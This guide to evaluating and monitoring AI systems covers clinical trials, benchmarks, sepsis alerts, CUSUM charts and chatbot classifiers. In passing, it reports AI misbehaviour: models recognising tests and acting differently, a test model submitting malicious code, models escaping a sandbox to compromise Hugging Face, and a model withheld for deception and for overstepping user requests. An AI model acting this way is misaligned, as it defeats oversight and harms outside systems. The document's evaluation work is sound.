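### A randomized trial of AI in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial offers a better model for testing. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists working with the software to the procedure this would replace.

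*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

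Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose a tougher main measure, the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one. They decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. The uncertainty ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so AI narrowly passed. The trial showed that AI was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

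Interval cancers are rare, so even with 106,000 participants the comparison rested on only about 175 of them, which limited what it could show. A claim to have excluded a rare harm after a pilot with 500 users is therefore open to question.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the researchers had also checked for harm after the first 80,000 women and confirmed that cancer detection had not fallen. The final result is strong evidence for using AI this way in a program like Sweden's. A clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram would need its own test because it starts from a different baseline.

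### What is different about language models

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot built on a large language model to settle claims. The same principles apply, but the usual evidence is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and these scores can mislead in several ways.

If the test questions were online when the developer trained the model, the model may have memorized the answers without learning the skill being tested. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a program that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that process images and text, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. The insurer can do something similar on a small scale by writing questions from last month's claims and keeping them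 from the vendor until the test.

A high score can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

Repeated testing matters because a model that usually answers a question correctly may not do so every time. If a model is right in five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%. If four of those six tries are picked at random, the chance that at least one is right is 100%, but the chance that all four are right is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer. A developer who wants to show what a model can do will report the 100% figure, but an insurer that handles thousands of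 similar claims needs to know the 33% figure.

Kelly and colleagues therefore counted a family as reliably solved only if a model got all 16 answers right, four for each variant. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but reliably solved 86% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reliably solved the most, at 92%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by less than 7 percentage points on single tries but by 29 points on families reliably solved.

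On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A single test run will find the consistent failures, but reliably finding the intermittent ones requires repeated runs. The insurer would therefore need to ask about each sample claim several times and in several wordings, and count a claim as passed only if every answer is acceptable.

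The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these percentages aren't failure rates for everyday use. Individual human volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether the same person would answer a question correctly four times in a row. The insurer should give its human claims handlers the same repeated test before deciding that the chatbot is too erratic.

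### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a sepsis alert, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has a section on models reasoning about how they will be graded. OpenAI also warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and told readers to weigh this warning alongside its findings on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

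This undermines the rule of three, which assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, 30,000 clean trials are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using real past conversations, with personal details removed, and by leaving out obvious signs such as invented company names. They can also compare how the model behaves in testing and in the first weeks of limited use. These methods don't rule out the problem, so a clean result in a test for deliberate misconduct is less trustworthy than one in a test of arithmetic.

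### What NIST's guidance covers

NIST's main document on benchmarks is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which it released in January 2026 and opened to comment until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages of evaluation: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. Benchmarks are most useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money.

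Buyers are most likely to neglect the first stage. An insurer that tests its chatbot on a famous mathematics benchmark, for example, does not learn whether the chatbot applies the exclusions in a flood policy. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to also treat reliability as an objective in its own right, since the draft concentrates on what models are capable of. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* support this recommendation.

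NIST AI 800-3 offers statistical methods that often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely. NIST demonstrated them on 22 models and three benchmarks. A buyer who doesn't need the mathematics should at least ask for a margin of error, because a two-point lead on 200 questions is usually noise.

The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on November 24 and is open for comment. *Uplift* is the difference that access to AI makes to what people can do, so measuring it requires a comparison with people who don't have the AI, which is another use of the baseline principle.

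There is less guidance on agents. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes whose members include the United States, completed its first document on best practice in July 2026. The network excluded tests of agents from the document's scope, along with tests in which people try to break a system's safeguards (NAAIMES, 2026). Agents raise extra questions, such as how to configure the *sandbox*, the closed environment in which a test takes place.

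### When the test itself can do harm

The sandbox matters because an agent can act on whatever it can reach. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a model internet access during a test, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later reported that no harm had resulted. PYMNTS reported a more damaging failure at OpenAI, whose models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

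A live internet connection makes a test more realistic and so more informative, but it also exposes real systems to any dangerous behavior being tested. Testers run these tests because the behavior might occur, so they should assume that it will. They can give the agent imitation websites and accounts, use passwords that open nothing real, block outside connections by default, and have someone watch the run who can stop it. A test that needs live access is a small deployment and should go through the same approval.

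Ordinary software needs similar care. A test copy of the sepsis alert that is still connected to the hospital's paging system could send a nurse to a patient who doesn't exist.

### Deciding what to do with the result

The hospital should write down what each result will lead to before it runs the test. By the end of a test the organization has usually paid for the software and announced a launch date, and people in that position are good at finding reasons why 68% is close enough to 70%. For the silent run of 119 cases, the plan could look like this:

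| Result of the silent run | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least 92 cases caught in time, false-positive rate of 12% or less | Start a staged trial on a few wards |
| At least 92 cases caught, but too many false alerts | Redesign the alert and test it again |
| 84 to 91 cases caught | Delay, and run a new test with about 500 cases |
| Fewer than 84 cases caught (below 70%) | Do not deploy |
| Good results in the emergency department, poor results on the wards | Consider use in the emergency department only, after a test there |

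A *redesign* might mean a higher alert threshold or a nurse who checks each alert first. The hospital must then test the new version on new patients, because if it tries ten thresholds on the same 119 cases and keeps the best one, part of that threshold's success will be luck. The hospital should also rerun the cases that went wrong before, which engineers call regression testing. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-6 Astra, by checking the model against *jailbreaks* (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing.

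*Restricted use* limits the system to the places, people or tasks for which the evidence is good. Epic's revised model, for example, could plausibly be restricted to the emergency department, because Wong and colleagues found signs that it works better on sepsis that begins outside the hospital. But a restriction works only if it is enforced. If it is only written in the manual, a ward can still switch the alert on. A setting that only the chief medical officer can change will probably prevent this.

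In a *staged release*, the system reaches more people only as each group's results come in. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model to select customers in September 2026, before general availability, and describes it as the company's first with critical cybersecurity capability. A staged release needs a condition for moving to the next stage, because otherwise the stages only slow down a full release. The hospital could require 60 more confirmed cases and no broken limits before it adds the next wards.

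*Delay* is right when the evidence is incomplete and more is on the way. It should come with a date and a list of what is missing, or people may lose patience and launch the system without that evidence. *No deployment* is right when the system fails and nobody has a credible fix, or when the existing procedure is just as good. The hospital would then still have 350 late cases a year, so the nurse's checklist it considered at the start would be worth testing.

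Companies sometimes withhold a product that is nearly ready. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Ray (2026) reported for TheWrap, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that Jain also said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back.

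The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while TheWrap and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. By November, Kelly and colleagues were testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so in practice the company skipped a version.

The decision is good evidence that testing can stop a launch, even a few weeks before the planned date and while competitors are releasing models quickly. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the test, because OpenAI set the standard itself and the statements in these reports gave no threshold for deception or unauthorized action. Outsiders cannot tell from those statements how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether its successor had to meet the same standard.

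## Setting up regular monitoring of a deployed system

If the hospital's sepsis alert passes its silent run and staged trial and goes live on every ward, the hospital needs a plan for monitoring it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring plans used at Stanford Health Care. Each plan names the measures, when staff review them, who has to act when a measure changes, and what that person will do. The measures cover whether the system is running, whether it is still accurate, and whether patients and clinicians still benefit from it. Tying each measure to an action keeps the plan short, because there is little point in paying to track a measure that nobody has to act on.

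### Six things to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality covers whether the system still works as intended, and operations covers whether the service stays up. Human factors covers how people and the system interact. Security covers attacks and misuse, compliance covers laws and other rules, and large-scale impacts covers effects that reach well beyond the individual user.

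A monitoring plan for the sepsis alert could look like this. Some of the limits come from the hospital's risk list, and the others were chosen for this example.

| Category | Measure | How often | Limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Sensitivity | At each confirmed case | A running total of 4 on the chart described below, or less than 70% over a quarter | Chief medical officer |
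| Functionality | False-positive rate | Monthly | Above 12% | Chief nursing officer |
| Operations | Outages and missing laboratory results | Continuously, by an automated check | An outage of more than 30 minutes, or twice the usual share of missing results for a day | Chief information officer |
| Human factors | Prompt responses to alerts | Monthly | Below 88% | Chief nursing officer |
| Human factors | Routine checks on patients without alerts | Monthly sample of 100 patients | More than 2 skipped | Head of ward nursing |
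| Security | Changes to the alert's settings | Daily | Any change without approval | Chief information officer |
| Compliance | Use of the score for other purposes, such as allocating beds | Quarterly | One confirmed case | Director of intensive care |
| Large-scale impacts | Antibiotic use across the hospital | Yearly | A rise of 10% without more timely sepsis treatment | Chief medical officer |

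Sepsis deaths matter most, but the table omits them because chance alone can raise or lower a yearly total of about 100 by 19.

The NIST report examines what practitioners find difficult. In April and May 2025, CAISI held one workshop with 33 federal experts, another with 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 people, including model developers, companies that deploy AI and academic researchers. Its staff also collected 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into categories, and the staff did the same with excerpts from the papers. This is a reasonable way to identify difficulties, but it doesn't test whether any monitoring method works.

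The gap that affected every category was the lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. Participants also complained about cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and the lack of a good way to share incidents. Other gaps were specific to one category:

- For functionality, organizations lack verified outcomes to compare outputs with, and they struggle to set baselines and limits.
- For operations, the logs are scattered across many computer systems.
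- Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them.
- The main security difficulty is detecting systems that behave differently when someone is watching.
- Few organizations track violations of their terms of service, which is a compliance gap.
- Incident logs can miss large-scale harms that are spread thinly over thousands of people.

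Participants also left basic questions open, including who should monitor a system, who should fix any problems found, and how often to check. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

A measure is worth computing only as often as enough new data arrive to change it. The hospital sees about 19 sepsis cases a week, so an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% could easily score 63% one week and 95% the next. A weekly sensitivity figure is therefore close to useless, whereas an automated check can detect an outage within minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) supplements weekly or monthly reviews with reviews triggered by events, such as an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update.

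According to IHI, some health organizations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. They need each other's knowledge, since one person may not be able to recognize both a broken data feed and an implausible diagnosis. But shared responsibility can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act, so one of them should have the authority to switch the system off.

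### What to log

For each score, the log should record:

- the time, the software version and the alert threshold
- the inputs as the software received them, including any that were missing
- the score, and whether an alert went out
- who received the alert, what they did and when
- the verified outcome, added later.

Monitoring should also record the patients for whom the software gave no score. The sepsis model in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, for example, rejects cases that look unfamiliar or contain data entry errors. If the share of rejected cases doubles, accuracy on the remaining patients may look fine while more patients go without any alert.

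Inputs matter because the fault is often outside the model. If the laboratory's results start arriving an hour late, the alert will miss more cases, and a log of scores alone would make it look as though the model had gotten worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data preparation, the model, the computers it runs on and the work in which people use its output. (Agents have a further layer.) Across 94 academic and industry sources, it found that monitoring concentrates on the model and that no source covered the whole system.

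Detailed logs contain private information. Participants in NIST's workshops worried that monitoring could itself harm privacy and security. The hospital should limit who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them, but it has to keep them long enough to add the outcomes.

### Kinds of drift

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, divide the causes of a fall in performance into three kinds of change.

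**The outcome becomes more or less common.** A bad flu season may bring more sepsis, and a larger share of alerts will then be correct even if the software works as before.

**The inputs change.** The hospital might buy new monitors that read pulse rates slightly higher, or start admitting older patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission got worse because it relied on breathing rate and how patients arrived, both of which the pandemic affected.

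**The relationship between inputs and outcome changes.** Suppose doctors start giving antibiotics earlier. Patients with a given temperature and blood pressure are now less likely to develop sepsis than before, so part of what the model learned is no longer true. This kind of change is usually the hardest to detect, because every input can look normal.

Monitoring inputs gives the earliest warning, because the hospital has today's pulse readings today and doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. But a change in the inputs may be harmless. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) discusses cases in which a drift detector finds a real change but the model performs as well as before. Indirect monitoring can also miss drift that matters to patients, as Okunola warns in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

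The system's own outputs are also available immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracks how often an imaging AI reports each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and checks whether the odds of a finding have doubled or halved. Changes that large are worth catching quickly, but smaller ones would stay hidden. With the sepsis alert, for example, the hospital expects about 52 alerts a week, and chance alone can move that number by about 13 in either direction. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would remove about two alerts a week, too few to notice in the weekly total.

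The warning from outcomes comes last but is the most meaningful, because it shows directly whether the alert is missing patients. The hospital needs to monitor both inputs and outcomes. A change in inputs should prompt a check of the data feeds and a closer look at recent cases, but the hospital should rarely switch the alert off for that reason alone.

### Drift in a government health algorithm

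The Department of Veterans Affairs' Care Assessment Needs algorithm predicts whether a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated its scores for 7.2 million veterans (27.8 million observations) and compared the scores from 2016 to 2020 with what happened in the following months.

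Veterans with scores in the top tenth counted as high-risk, a cutoff the department uses in several programs. Of those flagged in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. The false-positive rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but across more than 5 million people that meant about 18,000 more false positives. No significant drift occurred between 2016 and 2018, and most of the changes in the inputs came with the pandemic.

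Kolla and colleagues found large changes in the distribution of 19 inputs, including office visits, hospital stays and blood pressure. Retraining the algorithm without the inputs they had linked to the drift did not reduce the drift on any of their measures.

The paper's own figures suggest that the share of correct flags fell mainly because fewer veterans were hospitalized or died. That rate dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the algorithm still flagged the tenth of veterans it ranked at highest risk. Its sensitivity hardly changed, at about 48% in both years. If sensitivity had stayed exactly the same, the drop in cases alone would have cut the share of correct flags to about 14.4%, almost the whole decline.

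A team that monitored only the share of correct flags would have concluded that the model was failing. Monitoring only the inputs would have left 19 possible causes to check. The hospital should therefore track sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the number of sepsis cases together. The drift still caused a problem, because the department uses the high-risk group to judge whether its sickest patients get palliative care, and that group now included more people who were not as sick.

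### Finding out who really had sepsis

Outcome monitoring needs ground truth, which can be late, distorted or missing.

The delay is fairly short for sepsis. If doctors confirm each diagnosis within two weeks of discharge, the sensitivity figures are a few weeks old. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay a five-year loan has to wait much longer. In the meantime, it can use early signs such as missed payments, provided it later checks how well they predicted defaults.

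Distortion is harder to deal with, because a useful alert changes the outcomes that staff use to judge it. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and the patient gets antibiotics in time, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis. The alert is then logged as false, so preventing more cases can make the system look less accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that the tests and treatments prompted by an alert can also inflate its measured performance. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI in radiology, warns of this kind of feedback loop between recommendations and outcomes.

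The hospital can reduce the problem by asking two doctors to review a sample of cases without telling them which cases triggered an alert. The doctors should judge from the patient's condition before treatment as far as possible. Some distortion will remain, because nobody can know what would otherwise have happened to a patient who was treated early. Withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients could give a cleaner answer, but it would need ethical approval, and many hospitals would reasonably refuse if they believe the system saves lives.

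Cases the system misses are the most dangerous, because staff usually look harder at patients with an alert than at those without one. When an alert fails to fire, clinicians, patients and families have nothing to report. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) notes that hospitals have traditionally learned of safety problems from these groups, and that AI risks are difficult to detect this way.

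If the alert detects 800 of the 1,000 cases in a year, but staff learn of only 100 of the 200 it missed, they will calculate a sensitivity of 800 ÷ 900, or 89%. The hospital would then think the alert was performing better than the vendor promised.

Reviewing a random sample of the 17,300 patients without alerts corrects this. Suppose reviewers read 1,800 of their records and find 21 cases of sepsis. Scaling up to all 17,300 patients gives 21 × 17,300 ÷ 1,800, or about 202 missed cases, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 80%. The sample has to be random because nurses choosing the records would pick patients they already suspected had sepsis.

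With only 21 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 72% to 86%. The hospital can narrow this range with the same effort by concentrating its review where missed cases are likely. Suppose 1,300 of the patients without alerts had both a blood culture and antibiotics. Reviewers read all of those records and find 180 cases, then read a random 500 of the other 16,000 and find none. By the rule of three, the rate among those 16,000 patients is probably below 3 in 500, which means at most about 96 cases. Sensitivity is then between 74% and 82%.

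*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for systems in which one AI approves or rejects another's output. Human reviewers should sample the rejected outputs as well as the accepted ones, because the judging AI may fail to detect the harm.

### A CUSUM chart for missed cases

About 83 of the hospital's patients have sepsis in a typical month. Even if the alert's true sensitivity stays at 80%, the sensitivity measured each month will range from about 71% to 89% by chance. A manager who reacts to every bad month will waste a lot of time, but waiting for the annual report is worse. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a German system of yearly hospital reviews in which up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any intervention.

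A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart lets the hospital use each case as it comes in. The hospital picks the performance it expects, here 80% sensitivity, and a level that it wants to hear about quickly, here 70%. Each confirmed case then changes a running total by the logarithm of how much likelier that result would be at 70% than at 80%:

- A missed case adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.405.
- A detected case subtracts 0.134, because ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.134.

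The total never drops below zero. Without that rule, a good year would push the total far down, and a later decline would take months to bring it back up. Six cases might go like this:

| Case | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Detected | −0.134 | 0.271 |
| 4 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.676 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.405 | 1.081 |
| 6 | Detected | −0.134 | 0.947 |

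When the alert misses two cases in ten, the total tends to fall by about 0.26 per ten cases, so it stays near zero. When it misses three in ten, the total tends to rise by about 0.28 per ten cases. The hospital investigates if the total reaches 4, which would happen after ten misses in a row or a longer stretch of mediocre results.

A standard approximation gives the average number of cases before an alarm:

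- If sensitivity is still 80%: (e⁴ − 4 − 1) ÷ 0.0257 ≈ 1,900 cases
- If sensitivity has fallen to 70%: (e⁻⁴ + 4 − 1) ÷ 0.0282 ≈ 107 cases

The divisors are the average fall and the average rise per case. With 1,000 cases a year, the hospital would get a false alarm about every two years and catch a real fall after five to six weeks, plus the time doctors need to confirm the diagnoses.

A lower limit catches a fall sooner and causes more false alarms:

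| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a fall to 70% | Extra missed cases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 625 cases (seven to eight months) | 73 cases (about four weeks) | 7 |
| 4 | 1,900 cases (about two years) | 107 cases (five to six weeks) | 11 |

Each time the alert really deteriorates, the lower limit spares three or four patients a late diagnosis, but the hospital has to investigate one or two false alarms a year. The lower limit is probably worth using if an investigation takes an afternoon, but not if it means switching the alert off for a week. The hospital could also use both limits, so that the data scientist checks the logs at 3 and the matter goes to the chief medical officer at 4.

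These numbers are approximate. The real intervals are somewhat longer, because the total usually jumps past the limit instead of landing exactly on it. The numbers are also averages, so one fall might be detected after 50 cases and another after 200. Hubig and colleagues recommend setting the limit by simulation and provide free software for doing so. Prathapan, a researcher at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has described a similar tool that starts from the false-alarm rate a hospital can accept.

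The choice of baseline matters more than the approximation. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes one hospital's sepsis alert, which had a target of 80% sensitivity and reached 76% in use. At a steady 76%, the chart above would raise a false alarm about a change roughly every 400 cases. The hospital should instead set its baseline from the first few months of live results. If that baseline is well below what the vendor promised, the hospital will have found an important shortfall before it starts the chart.

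CUSUM charts also work poorly when cases are rare. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most charts for small hospitals failed to raise an alarm within a year of poor performance. A rural hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year would need about two years to collect 107 cases. It would do better to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same software in the same way.

### Watching how staff use the alert

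An alert that performs stably still fails if nurses stop responding to it. *Prospective evaluation* reports that an earlier alert at the same hospital produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The threshold for its successor was a compromise that kept false alerts low, which is partly why sensitivity fell short of 80%.

The hospital can calculate what share of alerts staff must act on promptly. If staff relied on the alert alone and it detected 80% of cases, they would need to act promptly on 87.5% of correct alerts (0.70 ÷ 0.80) to meet the hospital's minimum of catching 70% of cases in time. Nobody knows at the time which alerts are correct, so the plan requires staff to act promptly on at least 88% of all alerts.

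The overall response rate combines correct and false alerts. Dismissing a false alert after a quick look at the patient is good nursing, but dismissing a correct one can be fatal. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital should calculate the response rate separately for correct alerts, of which there are about 67 a month. It should also compare wards and shifts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests monitoring clusters of overrides by clinicians, the time clinicians spend on the system's output, and reports of near misses. A cluster of overrides on one ward might mean that its staff are tired or that the alert works badly for that ward's patients, and the hospital can only find out which by reviewing the cases.

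The hospital also needs to choose carefully what it counts as a response. If it measures how quickly nurses click "acknowledge", they will soon click faster without necessarily reaching the patient any sooner. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. A new set of vital signs in the patient's record is better evidence that somebody went to the bedside.

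Over-reliance, in which staff stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alert, is harder to detect because everything seems to go smoothly. The monthly sample of routine checks will catch some of it. The hospital can also count how many of the cases missed by the alert were found in time by staff on their own. The silent run provides only a rough baseline for this count, because at 80% sensitivity the alert would miss only about 24 of the 119 cases. If staff found half of those unaided before launch and find a quarter of such cases a year later, they are relying on the alert too much.

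*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) lists both over-reliance and de-skilling, the gradual loss of ability through lack of practice. An occasional shift or training exercise without the alert would help staff keep the skills they will need during the next outage.

The same checks suit office work. If the log of the federal hiring tool shows that an official approves each summary within ten seconds, nobody is reading the applicants' files.

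### Results for different patients

A group that makes up a tenth of sepsis patients takes a year to reach the 100 cases at which the risk list's 70% limit applies. If the alert's true sensitivity for the group is 80%, the sensitivity measured over 100 cases has less than a 1% chance of falling below 70%. But if the true sensitivity is exactly 70%, that chance is still only about even. A yearly result that stays within the limit is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong for a small group.

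A separate CUSUM chart for each group would help a little, but it would still take about a year to catch a fall to 70% in a group of that size. If the hospital runs one chart for each of ten age groups, the charts will together produce about one false alarm every two years, the same as a single chart for all patients.

Wong and colleagues compared the revised Epic model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that its performance was closely associated with how common sepsis was in each group. So when a group's results look worse, the hospital should first check whether that group has a different rate of sepsis or different illnesses. Even if such a difference explains the gap, the gap still matters because patients in that group get a worse alert.

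### Checks after an update

A vendor can change a model overnight, so the contract should require notice of every update and let the hospital delay it. The hospital can keep a fixed set of past admissions with confirmed outcomes and run the new version on them. Because the patients are the same, any difference from the old version's scores comes from the software.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends pairing such a fixed set with clinicians' review of new cases, since old cases cannot show whether a system still suits today's patients. For a large update, the hospital can also run the old version silently beside the new one for a few weeks. It should then restart the CUSUM chart with a new baseline.

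The hospital needs to decide in advance what result would block an update. *AEGIS*, a framework for managing changes to medical AI, gives an example in which an updated sepsis model is rejected if its sensitivity is below 65%, and the threshold for clinical review is 66%. A stage for human review between approval and rejection is sensible, but a gap of one percentage point is too narrow to be much use because a few hundred sepsis cases are too few to distinguish 65% from 66%.

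A new version of the record system, a new laboratory machine or a revised treatment guideline can also affect the alert, even if the alert's own software hasn't changed. The people who run the alert should be on the mailing lists where the hospital announces such changes, as Feng and colleagues advise.

### How much monitoring there is in practice

Among US hospitals that used machine learning in their record systems in 2024, 58.1% evaluated and monitored it after launch, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share checking for accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7% in a year, and the share checking for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and one that checked its model only once could probably answer yes, so the share that have set limits and named someone to act when they are crossed is likely lower.

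*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found that 66% of the 2,203 hospitals in a 2025 survey used predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts, and 77% used generative AI. Radiology has more FDA-approved AI tools than any other part of health care, but Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most of the radiology tools in use lack robust performance monitoring.

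The situation outside medicine seems similar. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), 77% of the practitioners surveyed said they monitored their systems in production. Automated methods were the most common, at 47%, while 9% relied on complaints and other feedback from users.

Cost is part of the reason. Keyes and colleagues name effort and expense as obstacles for health systems with limited resources, and IHI says that most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor comprehensively. In the sepsis example, if each record takes ten minutes, the yearly review of 1,800 patients without alerts takes 300 hours, or about two months of one person's time, for a single piece of software. A hospital with 40 such systems can't do this for all of them, which is a good reason to reserve these reviews for systems whose errors can kill patients.

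Organizations that do pay for monitoring have little evidence about which methods work. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it on a system in live use. The hospital can run a small test of its own. It can take a month of old data, change some of the detected cases to misses, feed the data to a copy of its monitoring system, and time how long it takes for somebody to call the chief medical officer.

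## Monitoring chatbots and agents

The monitoring plan for the sepsis alert depends on a yes-or-no answer that doctors can confirm within weeks, for a condition that affects one admission in 20. An insurer that puts a chatbot on its claims line has none of these advantages. If a customer asks whether her policy covers water in the basement, dozens of differently worded replies would be acceptable, and a reply could be bad in a way that nobody listed in advance. The insurer has no verified outcome to check the reply against unless it pays someone to determine one. The worst replies, such as one that encourages a desperate customer to self-harm, may occur once in 100,000 conversations.

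Agents are even harder to monitor than chatbots because they act over many steps. A claims agent might read a policy, look up bank details, email a repair firm and send a payment. Each step can look reasonable on its own even if the agent is paying the same claim twice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring such systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

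AI companies therefore use several methods together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes real-time automated checks on conversations, human review, summaries of how people use the model, and investigations of suspicious accounts. OpenAI also combines automated checks with human review, and the AI Agent Index, a public catalog of agents, lists account monitoring and bans among the company's safeguards.

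### Classifiers on live traffic

A *classifier* is a model that sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does. Anthropic runs several at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm. If one flags a likely attempt to produce malware, the company can give the chatbot additional instructions mid-conversation or, in a few cases, stop its reply.

Classifiers are fast enough to read everything, and they work best on harms that are described in advance and visible in a single exchange. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give an example of what classifiers miss. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and the difference appears only across many requests.

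Rare harms cause a further problem, even for a good classifier. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 10 of which are harmful, and its classifier has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

- Harmful conversations flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The classifier raises about 1,009 flags a day, of which 9 are correct, and misses one harmful conversation. At five minutes per flag, review takes about 84 hours a day, which would require more than ten people working eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends.

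The same classifier's flags would be right much more often for a more common problem. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, according to The Decoder. If 0.15% of the million conversations showed these signs, the classifier would flag 1,350 of them along with about 1,000 others, so 57% of its flags would be right.

Volume matters too. An insurer with 2,000 conversations a day would get about two false flags a day, which one person could check quickly. At the same rate of harm, it would see a harmful conversation only about once every 50 days.

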